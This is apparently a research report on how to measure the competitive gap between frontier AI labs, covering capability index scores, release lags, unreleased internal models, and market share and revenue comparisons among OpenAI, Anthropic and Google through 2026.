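A lab can stay in first place for a long time without a large lead. For four weeks in the middle of OpenAI's 216 days in first place, its o3-pro was only 0.6 points ahead of xAI's Grok 4. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's lead was 3.1 points. If the theory is that small leads make developers careless, those four weeks count as a close race, but the period after GPT-5's release perhaps doesn't.

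Epoch also didn't test whether any change of leader was statistically significant. GPT-4's year in the lead ended when Claude 3 Opus scored 0.3 points higher, though both models' margins of error covered several points. Epoch says several leads would become moderately longer if only significant changes counted.

### Scores that change afterwards

Epoch's recalculations can change which lab was ahead at a past date, as they did for June 2026. They usually make little difference to the overall ranking, but a small change in scores can reverse a lead of a point or less.

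The gap between two models can change when Epoch recalculates its scores, even if the models themselves stay the same. In scores calculated from data up to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 2.0 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. By the spring of 2026, GPT-5.2 was 0.3 points ahead, and it stayed narrowly ahead in later versions of the scores. The first set also included some models from before 2023, but Epoch says this made little difference to the rankings. At 14 points a year, the 2.3-point swing equals about two months of progress.

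Something similar happened to OpenAI's 180-day lead. In the spring scores, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.7 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, so Google interrupted that lead for two weeks from 19 February 2026. In the September scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 1.6 points behind GPT-5.3 Codex, which removed the interruption.

The right version of the index depends on the research question. The latest scores are the best estimate of how good the models were. But if a lab's managers cut testing because the index ranked the lab second, a researcher studying that decision needs a saved copy of the version they saw at the time.

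The published margins of error are also easy to misuse. The usual test for comparing two models' Arena ratings treats the errors in those ratings as independent. On the ECI, the errors in two models' scores can be strongly correlated, because the models are tested on many of the same benchmarks. If the method overestimates how hard those benchmarks are, both scores will be too high.

Epoch handles this with a paired bootstrap, which resamples benchmark scores much as Arena used to resample votes, and compares the two models within each recalculation. Suppose three recalculations give Alder's model scores of 160, 162 and 164, and Birch's 159, 161 and 163. Alder's model is one point ahead every time, even though the two ranges overlap almost completely and would suggest a tie if compared on their own.

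Epoch AI used this method to measure how far models with downloadable weights were behind closed ones between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months by that rule, and six months if the open model's published score had to be higher. The average gap of 8 points would be about seven months at a rate of 14 points a year. All three figures come from the same index, and they differ mainly in how readily they count the open model as having caught up.

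### Changing the tests changes the gap

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines benchmarks more simply, as a weighted average. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 5, which replaced several old tests with new or harder ones. With the release, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one widened from 3 points to 12.

That open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer, Moonshot, hadn't yet released the weights. The best model that people could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. So open models were 3, 12 or 26 points behind in the same month, depending on the version of the index and on whether a model counted as open when its weights had been promised but not released.

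A point on the new version isn't the same as a point on the old one, so it would be wrong to say that the gap quadrupled. The gap can't be converted into months either, because that requires knowing how fast scores rise, and a new scale has no earlier scores to calculate this from. Globaia, which publishes a chart of the AI race since 2023, switched to the ECI in November because version 5 had re-scored only the newest models. Artificial Analysis launched a second scale, the Progress Index, alongside version 5 for comparing models over time. It uses item response theory, the same family of methods as the ECI's formula, and Artificial Analysis says that it stays consistent over time.

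Part of the difference between versions 4.3 and 5 may arise because 60% of the version 5 index depends on tests whose questions or answers are private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, or on very similar ones. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found open models roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private tests, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. For each benchmark, it measured how long after the first closed model an open model reached each of a series of score levels.

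Training on public tests is the obvious explanation, but poor hosting is another. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. That would make the gap on private tests look too large. Both probably contribute, but nobody has measured how much each does.

The same analysis found that open models had been falling further behind since January 2025. Cloutier and colleagues concluded almost the opposite in August 2026, that open models were taking half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. The findings are less contradictory than they look because Cloutier and colleagues measured how long an open model took to match the first leading closed model of an era, while the other analysis kept measuring as closed models improved. An open model could match the first reasoning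 model quickly and still be far behind the best one available by then.

A public benchmark favours whichever lab trains hardest for it. Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of open models do this more than closed labs. Closed labs could do it too, and if only one of two labs did, they could score about the same on public tests but be months apart on private ones.

### Level on average

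The ECI formula simplifies each model's ability to a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests how well this works by comparing predicted scores with real ones. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. Its errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did the reverse.

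As on Arena, two models can tie on average even though each leads on different tests. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 was one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra, 58 to 57. GPT-6 Astra led by 11 points in physics and by four on scientific research tasks, while Opus 5.5 led by four on real coding tasks. Six models, including ones from Google, Meta and Moonshot, came first on at least one of the nine tests.

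Models can be nearly tied on one benchmark and further apart on another. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that the five best models at coding were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, but their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, were spread over 9.1 points. The developers reported many of these scores. If the coding scores had bunched up near the test's ceiling, the near-tie was mostly due to that ceiling.

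Epoch's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity help with this. To avoid floor and ceiling effects, Epoch calculates a model's index in a subject only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of that subject's benchmarks. It also rescales each index to the level of the general one, so a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is five points better at mathematics than expected from its general score.

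Averages also leave out cost. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting, which cost about $10 per task, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one point behind at 57. At low effort, Opus 5.5 scored 35 for $0.98 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27. Anthropic was therefore slightly ahead for customers who would pay any price, but OpenAI was 20 points ahead for those who would pay about a dollar per task.

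## Gaps in release dates, and models that are not released

Converting points into months requires a rate of progress, which keeps changing. Release dates avoid this problem because anyone can count the days between two launches. But "release gap" can mean three things, and only one of them measures how far apart two labs are.

The matching lag is the number of days from the release of one lab's model to the release of the first rival model that scores at least as high. The release interval is the time between a lab's own launches and measures its pace. The response time is how long a lab takes to launch something after a rival does, and is meant to measure its reaction to that launch.

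A lab can release a model soon after a rival does but take much longer to match the rival model's capability. In February 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 six days after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Fast Company Middle East reported that many people on social media called GLM-5 a cut-price alternative. But GLM-5 scored about nine points lower on the ECI, and on 1 September, 208 days after Opus 4.6 came out, Z.ai still had no model at that level in Epoch AI's data.

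### Working out a matching lag

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it scores 150.00 in Epoch AI's table of leading models. Google passed it with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, a lag of 103 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 109 days after GPT-5, but it scored only 149.62. Anthropic's lag is therefore 182 days, running until the release of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026.

Opus 4.5 scored 0.38 points below GPT-5, which added 73 days to Anthropic's lag, though the difference is far smaller than the error in the scores. In the version of the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, the difference was only 0.03 points. That version fixes GPT-5 at exactly 150 and gives Opus 4.5 a 90% range of 148.0 to 152.7, so Opus 4.5 could have been two points worse than GPT-5 or almost three points better. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* disregards differences as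 small as the one between these two scores, and under a similar rule Anthropic's lag would be 109 days.

Another option is to draw a straight line between a lab's successive best scores and see when it crosses the target of 150. Anthropic's line crosses it about five days after Opus 4.5, which gives a lag of 114 days. Google's line crosses it around the start of September, less than four weeks after GPT-5 came out, because Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 by more than three points. This method assumes steady progress between launches, which nobody outside Google can check. The interpolated lag is probably a better guide to how far apart the labs were than the plain lag, which shows how long customers waited.

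The next table uses the September scores to show how many days Google and Anthropic needed to match each OpenAI model that took first place on the ECI from September 2024 onward.

| OpenAI model | Released | Google's lag | Anthropic's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 200 | 165 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 104 | 156 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 | 222 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 161 | 167 |
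| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 103 | 182 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 42 | 121 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 245 | 126 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 189 | 112 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | over 180 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | over 131 | 47 |

Anthropic's median lag fell from 167 days for the first five models to 112 days for the last five. This is decent evidence that it was catching up long before it took the lead in June 2026.

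Google's column is easier to misread. Its lag fell from 216 days for o3 to 42 for GPT-5 Pro only because OpenAI released the four models one after another and Gemini 3 Pro ended all four lags on the same day. The drop doesn't show that Google was catching up throughout the year. Epoch AI's method for open models reduces this problem by calculating a lag for every day of the period and averaging them, so the result doesn't depend on how many models the leader launched.

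Recalculated scores can also change a lag by months. In the earlier table, xAI's Grok 4 and o3 both have 147.10 points, so Grok 4 matched o3 after 84 days. In the September scores, Grok 4 is 0.15 points below o3, and the first rival to match o3 is Gemini 3 Pro, after 216 days.

### Lags that have not closed yet

The two entries marked "over" are censored, meaning that the wait had not ended when Epoch AI downloaded the data on 1 September. Google had no model at the level of GPT-5.4 Pro or GPT-5.5 Pro by then, so the wait is at least 180 days for the first and at least 131 for the second.

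Dropping unfinished lags makes rivals look closer, because long waits are the most likely to be unfinished. Counting unfinished lags as if they had ended on 1 September has the same effect. The usual solution is the Kaplan-Meier method, which includes each unfinished lag for as long as it has lasted. At the length of each finished lag, from shortest to longest, it takes the share of the remaining lags that lasted longer, and it multiplies these shares together. The shortest of Google's ten lags is 42 days, and the other nine lasted longer. After 104 days, 70% are still open. The 131-day lag is unfinished, so it then leaves the calculation. Five of the remaining six lasted longer than 161 days, which lowers the share to 58%. The unfinished 180-day lag leaves next, and three of the remaining four lasted longer than 189 days, which lowers the share to 44%. This is the first time the share falls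 below half, so the estimated median is 189 days, compared with 175 if the unfinished lags are dropped and 171 if they are counted as ended.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October with a score of 166, so both lags had ended by then, after at most 222 and 173 days. The true median is therefore at most 181 days. The choice of method made little difference because only two of the ten lags were unfinished.

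Using only finished lags, those where a rival has already matched the model, matters much more for comparing recent months with earlier ones. If the data stop on 1 September, no finished lag for a model released on 1 June can be longer than 92 days. Recent lags will therefore look short whether or not labs are getting closer. A simple way to avoid this is to measure the share of models that a rival matched within a fixed time, such as 90 days, and leave out models released too recently to have had that long. By the table's figures, Google and Anthropic each matched one OpenAI model in ten within 90 days.

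Researchers can also measure the gap backwards, as the time since the leader was at the laggard's present level, without waiting for a future release. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes this from the forward gap, which is the time the laggard will need to reach the leader's present level. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, its preliminary score fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which made the backward gap between 4.4 and 5.3 months. The forward gap was about twice as long, because Chinese models were forecast to need 11 months to reach the best American model. If the leader has sped up recently, the backward gap will make a rival look closer than it is.

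### How often each lab releases

Epoch AI's September data also give release intervals. The figures below are median days between models that raised a lab's own best ECI score, grouped by the date of the later model:

| Lab | 2023 and 2024 | January 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 85 | 57 |
| Anthropic | 118 | 70 |
| Google | 143 | 81 |

Each median comes from between four and nine intervals, so the figures are rough, but all three labs sped up. That doesn't show that they got closer, because two labs could each release a model every two months while one stayed a year behind the other. A lab can also shorten its intervals by dividing the same progress among more launches. For example, GPT-5 Pro came 61 days after GPT-5 and was only 0.3 points better.

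The intervals between releases limit how precise a matching lag can be. If Anthropic typically improves its best public model every 70 days, a lag can be about two months longer than the time Anthropic's researchers needed to catch up.

### Two launches on the same day

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. The zero-day gap between them can't be a response time, because nobody can train a frontier model in a day. Counting from the rival's previous improvement gives 56 days for Anthropic (after GPT-5.2) and 73 days for OpenAI (after Claude Opus 4.5), but the dates are not evidence that either lab was responding to those models.

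A lab can move a launch in a day. Either company might have had a finished model and brought its announcement forward, or both might have picked the date independently. Short response times therefore mostly reflect scheduling. They are also common by chance. If OpenAI launches an improved model every 57 days whatever its rivals do, about one Anthropic launch in eight will be followed by an OpenAI launch within a week. To identify a reaction, researchers need to show that launches follow each other more closely than chance would predict, or find evidence that a company changed a date. Without either, it would be best to leave out the 5 February launches.

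The matching lag gives a better result for that day, although it isn't zero. In the September scores, GPT-5.3 Codex was 1.2 points ahead, and Anthropic took 112 days to match it. OpenAI took no time to match Opus 4.6, because GPT-5.2 Pro had scored slightly higher two months earlier.

### Caution makes a lab look further behind

All these measures have a deeper problem when the goal is to study caution. A release date depends on when a lab finished a model and on how long it then held the model back, so

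observed lag = development lag + trailing lab's delay − leader's delay

Suppose two invented labs, Alder and Birch, finish equally good models on 1 March. Alder releases its model immediately, while Birch tests its model for 60 days before release. Birch's matching lag is 60 days, although it was never behind. A researcher who compared lags with testing times would conclude that labs take more care when they are further behind, even though Birch's lag came entirely from its testing.

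The delays would cancel out if both labs tested for 60 days, but if only the leader did, its lead would look shorter than it was. The researcher would then find a careful leader with a rival close behind. The error can favour the race theory or count against it, depending on which lab waits.

By the September scores, OpenAI released nothing better than GPT-5.5 Pro between 23 April and 1 September 2026, its longest such gap since the one after GPT-4. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. Someone looking only at release dates would conclude that OpenAI's progress was slowing and that Anthropic was overtaking it.

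A release can also be late for reasons other than the lab's own caution. Export controls interrupted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to the company's earlier notices on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the model became unavailable, and Anthropic later restored it for some US organisations after the government approved.

The best remedy would be to date each model from its first use inside the lab, and to measure the gap to rivals before anyone decides how long to test it. Labs seldom publish those dates, though Anthropic did for one model in 2026.

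### Claude Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had not held such a review before. It announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after staff began using it, and decided not to make it generally available. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic feared that attackers would use it. Anthropic said its safety policy had not required this decision.

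Anthropic instead launched *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive security work. The blog of WaveSpeedAI, a vendor, lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Apple among the partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

The model's lead is hard to measure because Epoch AI's table has an entry for an early version but no score. Anthropic tested the model on its own version of the ECI, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and warned that the results aren't directly comparable with public scores. scaling01 still converted Anthropic's results to the public scale and got 161, with a 90% range of 158 to 166. The best public model on 7 April was GPT-5.4 Pro, with 157.9. A three-point lead is about two and a half months at 14 points a year, but at the low end of the range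 the lead is almost zero.

Anthropic found that its own progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it split the trend. This figure compares Claude with earlier Claude models, not with other labs' models. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi relays the writer Ramez Naam's reading that Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes whether that analysis means much.

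Cyber capabilities, the reason for the restriction, are a better place to look for a lead. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the announcement, and the tests disagree about whether it matched Mythos Preview:

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's cyber index | about 7 months ahead of trend | 2–3 months ahead of trend |
| CyberGym | 83.1% | 81.8% |
| AISI's expert-level tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% |
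| AISI's simulated company network | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| AISI's simulated industrial plant | 3 of 10 attempts | not completed |

Epoch AI built its index from about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test how well a model can construct an attack from a known flaw. On that index, GPT-5.5 was still about four months of progress behind Mythos Preview. In *How good is Mythos?*, pointestimate considers the CyberGym result the strongest evidence against a large jump. The CyberGym scores make it unlikely that Mythos Preview was several months ahead of trend, while the other tests had too little data to rule that out.

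The last three rows come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported the expert-level results, on which GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead. In the simulations, a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. The Mythos results shown here come from a newer version of the model than AISI had tested before, so they overstate what Anthropic had on 7 April. Ten attempts are also too few to distinguish six successes from three reliably.

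The results suggest that OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on short tasks within 16 days but remained behind on building exploits and perhaps on long attacks. AlgeriaTech's *A Model Too Capable to Ship Openly* reported that Anthropic's own team had expected rivals to need 6 to 18 months to catch up. That looks much too long as a forecast of overall capability, since GPT-5.5 Pro, released on the same day as GPT-5.5, has 161.3 points in Epoch AI's table, almost the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview.

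Anthropic itself released a model with similar capability, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, 105 days after its staff started using Mythos Preview. Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to the personal website mythos.one. Anthropic took the lead among public models that day in the scores that ProPakistani reported at the time, but its staff may have had the best model in the world since February.

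### The public gap and the internal gap

The internal gap is the distance between the best models that labs hold, released or not. It equals the public gap plus one lab's unreleased improvement minus the other's. For 7 April 2026, three ways of counting give three different answers:

| Models counted | Anthropic's best | OpenAI's best | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public models | Claude Opus 4.6, 155.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.9 | OpenAI ahead by 2.4 |
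| Public models and Mythos Preview | about 161 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.9 | Anthropic ahead by about 3 |
| Those models and GPT-5.5 Pro | about 161 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | about level |

The last row assumes that GPT-5.5 Pro was nearly finished 16 days before its release, which seems a safe assumption. It leaves out any better model that either lab had but never disclosed. The middle row shows what most commentators could see at the time, and it was probably the least accurate guide to how the two companies' research compared.

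Some models are never released to the public. One is "Model 2", which Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes as stronger than Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding, agents and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains without intending to release them. Such models have no release date, so a matching lag can't include them.

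How much Model 2 added to Anthropic's position depends on the measure. thezvi noted that it was only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, or about a month of progress. But on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. If a lab mainly worries about rivals automating their research, the second difference matters more, and a general index would largely miss it.

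OpenAI's disclosures have been less detailed. Astra was awaiting release, so it eventually appeared in the public scores, but with a delay. In November, as Parekh noted, OpenAI published a measurement of an internal model that was better than GPT-6.2 Astra. This confirms that OpenAI also had a stronger unreleased model, but one measurement isn't enough to place both labs' internal models on the same scale.

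Without such disclosures, outsiders can only estimate how much progress a typical delay hides. Mythos Preview spent 42 days in internal use before its announcement. In that time a lab gains 1.6 ECI points at a rate of 14 points a year, or 2.9 at the 25 points a year suggested by the late 2026 scores. The gap between two labs' public scores still matches their internal gap if both improve at the same rate and hold their models for equally long, but it is off by 1.6 to 2.9 points if one holds its models for six weeks longer. That error is as large as most of the gaps between Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, so public scores can't establish which of the two was ahead internally.

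### What rivals probably know

Labs know more than the public about these gaps, but what they know varies from lab to lab. Google was a Glasswing partner, so its engineers could use Mythos Preview, although Anthropic's terms limited them to security work. Rivals may also have heard of the model before its announcement. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that it leaked on 26 March, but is a weak source for the date.

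Outside evaluators see even more. METR and Epoch AI both tested Mythos Preview before its release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February risk report, lists non-public evidence that Anthropic supplied, including internal monitoring results and passages missing from the published report. Competitors see none of this unless someone publishes it.

Official disclosures are available to everyone, but they come out late. Anthropic's August report described the company as it was on 15 July. According to SiliconANGLE, these reports appear every three to six months, so the latest information could be seven months old just before a new one comes out.

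The biggest difference is that every lab can test its own unreleased models. On 7 April, Anthropic published Mythos Preview's scores on many standard benchmarks. OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.5 and could compare the two models that afternoon, so it probably knew that it was close. Anthropic could not make the same comparison. If its staff expected a lead of at least six months, the two companies held very different beliefs about the gap for the next 16 days.

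## Shifts in market share, usage and revenue

Two labs can have equally good models and very different numbers of customers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave Anthropic first place on the ECI in June 2024, but at the end of that year Anthropic's revenue was less than a fifth of OpenAI's. In April 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue while OpenAI led the ECI. Customers also choose models for their price, out of habit, or because their office software already includes one, so researchers have to measure commercial closeness separately from model quality.

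### Four kinds of market share

A lab's share of consumers depends on how many people use its chatbot in a week or month. Many of these users pay nothing, so losing them reduces the lab's reach before it reduces its income. The lab may respond by rushing out features that people will notice.

Business adoption is the share of companies that pay a lab anything. It shows whether a lab is losing accounts, but a company with one subscription counts as much as a company that spends millions.

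Token share measures how much work each lab's models do. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and labs usually charge developers by the token. Developers can often switch models with little effort, so a lab's token share may fall soon after a rival launches a model.

Of the three measures, revenue bears most directly on a lab's survival, because it pays for the computing power used to build the next models. Even the leader can face this pressure. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company, lists $69.8 billion of purchase and lease commitments due in the 12 months after September 2026, more than twice Anthropic's revenue in the previous nine months. Caution can also reduce revenue directly. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue over those nine months, or about $2 billion.

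Commercial pressure can also encourage caution. In a 2024 survey quoted by Willison (2024), organisations that switched models mentioned security and safety (46%) slightly more often than price (44%) or performance (42%). They probably meant data protection more than catastrophes, but a lab that fears losing such customers still has a reason to test more.

### Consumers

Anthropic has never been close to OpenAI among consumers. In August 2026, according to Sacra, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, and Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users. Monthly totals include people who don't use an app every week, so ChatGPT was probably well ahead of Gemini too. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, the analyst Nate Elliott called Claude uncompetitive as a consumer platform.

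The gap is smaller among paying users. OpenAI had over 100 million by the autumn. Anthropic had about 40 million customers, though that number covers a full year and includes businesses.

### Businesses on Ramp

Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, can see which of its customers pay each lab. Its AI Index covers more than 50,000 American businesses, according to VentureBeat (2026). These businesses are Ramp customers, so they may not be typical of American businesses.

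| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 32% | about 9% | – |
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% | – |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% | 4.5% |
| February 2026 | 34.4% | 24.4% | 4.7% |
| March 2026 | 35.2% | 30.6% | – |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% | – |

Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* announced that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in April 2026. The figures for April 2025 and March 2026 follow from the changes it reported. The October and January figures come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* and *Anthropic's breakout month*. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, was still bearish on Anthropic. But Anthropic was still ahead that summer, by 42.4% to 39.5%, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*.

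Anthropic could gain customers without OpenAI losing any, because some businesses paid both. In April 2026 the percentages of businesses paying each company added up to 66.7%, but only 50.6% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 16% must have paid both.

The index probably understates Google's position. As Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* points out, Gemini comes bundled with Google Workspace, which many businesses already buy. A company that uses Gemini every day may never make a payment that Ramp can identify as AI spending.

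### Two investors' surveys

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, found that Anthropic had passed OpenAI well before Ramp did. Its surveys give these shares of the enterprise market for language models:

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 50% | 12% | – |
| Late 2024 | 34% | 24% | – |
| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| November 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% |

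Menlo announced the crossover on 31 July 2025, in a press release that the National Law Review carried. A straight line between the surveys before and after the crossover would put it in spring 2025.

But the mid-2025 survey is weak evidence for a date. It covered 150 technical decision-makers at companies and start-ups building AI applications, according to TechBriefly (2025). If each person's answer counted as a vote for one lab, the margin of error on the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI would be about 12 points, and the gap was only seven. The real margin may be smaller, because Menlo Ventures (2025) asked what share of production use went to each lab. The November survey had 495 respondents, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. By the same rough method, its margin of error is about seven points, well below the 13-point gap it found.

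OpenAI was far ahead around the end of 2025 in a survey by a16z, another venture capital firm with investments in AI. OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models, and 78% of the chief information officers surveyed used its models in production, compared with 44% for Anthropic. The choice of respondents may explain much of the disagreement with Menlo's results. Menlo's mid-2025 sample included start-ups building AI products, which are likely to be heavy users of coding models, while a16z surveyed executives at established companies.

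### Revenue

Labs often describe their revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A lab that earns $2 billion in a month has a run rate of $24 billion.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | about $2.0 billion | $0.09 billion | 4% |
| End of 2024 | about $5.5 billion | $1 billion | 18% |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | $9 billion | 45% |
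| February 2026 | $25 billion | $14 billion | 56% |
| April 2026 | about $24 billion | $30 billion | 125% |
| August 2026 | over $40 billion | about $65 billion | about 160% |

Anthropic's figures up to April come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives the August figures and the combined totals used to calculate OpenAI's first two figures. Asplund's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* estimates OpenAI's run rate for the end of 2025 and February 2026. SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue* reports the monthly revenue used for OpenAI's April figure.

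Anthropic's run rate was $19 billion in March 2026, so it passed OpenAI's between March and April. Epoch AI had projected that this would happen in mid-2026, by assuming that Anthropic would keep growing about 10 times a year and OpenAI 3.4 times. Anthropic passed OpenAI sooner because its run rate more than tripled in the first quarter.

Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays a provider $100 to use a model, Anthropic records all $100 as revenue and treats the provider's share as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a source who estimated that counting OpenAI's way would lower Anthropic's figure by 6–10%. At that spring's pace of growth, a 10% reduction would have delayed the crossover by only about a week.

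Anthropic's recognised revenue, the amount that appears in its accounts, passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI earned $13.07 billion in 2025 and Anthropic earned $4.59 billion. In the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned $4.7 billion, while OpenAI would have earned about $6 billion at a rate of $2 billion a month. Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17.0 billion in the third. OpenAI earned about $6.7 billion and $10 billion in those quarters, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), which cited Bloomberg.

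There is no comparable series for Google, which builds Gemini into Search, Workspace and Android as well as selling it separately.

Revenue figures can be uncertain enough to create or remove a parity period. In late September 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion, but nine days later the Financial Times put it at nearly $50 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, traces the higher number to investors' attempts to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic. Anthropic's run rate was probably about $75 billion at the time, since it was $65 billion at the end of July and $81 billion at the end of October. The higher figure would put OpenAI within 10% of Anthropic, and the lower one would put it about a third below.

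OpenAI's third-quarter revenue fits the lower run rate of $50 billion. Its finance chief said the run rate grew 70% over the quarter, so a final rate of $50 billion implies a starting rate of about $29 billion. Steady growth between those rates would bring in about $9.7 billion, close to the $10 billion OpenAI reported. A final rate of $70 billion would imply $13.6 billion in revenue, so the higher rate could be right only if it included billions in partner sales that OpenAI doesn't record as its own revenue.

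OpenAI told investors that it expected to reach a revenue rate of $70 billion by the end of the year. In November, Parekh compared that forecast with Anthropic's $81 billion. The comparison makes the companies look closer than they were, because Anthropic had already reached its figure.

### Tokens and the effective number of developers

OpenRouter lets programmers use models from many companies through one connection. Its data cover only requests sent through it, so they leave out people who buy directly from a lab or use ChatGPT.

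OpenRouter publishes rankings of models by tokens processed. In the week ending 18 August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was third and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was ninth. These two positions can't show which lab was ahead overall, because each lab has several models in use. OpenRouter also warns that tokens don't translate directly into requests, users or spending.

Falling prices widen the gap between token volume and revenue. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that the effective price of a million tokens had fallen 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68. A lab that processed 50% more tokens at the lower price would earn 11% less.

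A market with many labs needs a summary of how its shares are distributed, and the effective number of developers is a common one. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. In Menlo's November 2025 survey, Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%, according to Aigazine. The squares are 0.160, 0.073, 0.044 and 0.006, which add up to 0.283. One divided by 0.283 is about 3.5, so the market was as concentrated as one with three and a half equal firms. (The remaining 4% barely matters, even if it all belongs to one company.)

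The same calculation gives 4.3 to 4.7 for mid-2025, depending on how the other developers split the 13% of the market that Menlo didn't assign to a named company. So by Menlo's figures, the market became more concentrated as Anthropic pulled ahead, although the two samples were quite different.

OpenRouter's data show the opposite trend over a longer period. Raman and colleagues found that between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold and the effective number of models rose 2.4-fold. People who choose a service for switching between models probably spread their work more widely than other customers, and some of the traffic comes from software that picks a model automatically. So the increase is good evidence that programmers using OpenRouter had more alternatives they were willing to use, but weak evidence about the whole market.

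This measure is more useful than the gap between two labs for theories in which danger depends on the number of rivals, such as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. The measure gives little weight to a fifth lab with 1% of the market, which a plain count would treat as a full competitor. But it doesn't identify the leader, so it would stay the same if Anthropic and OpenAI swapped shares.

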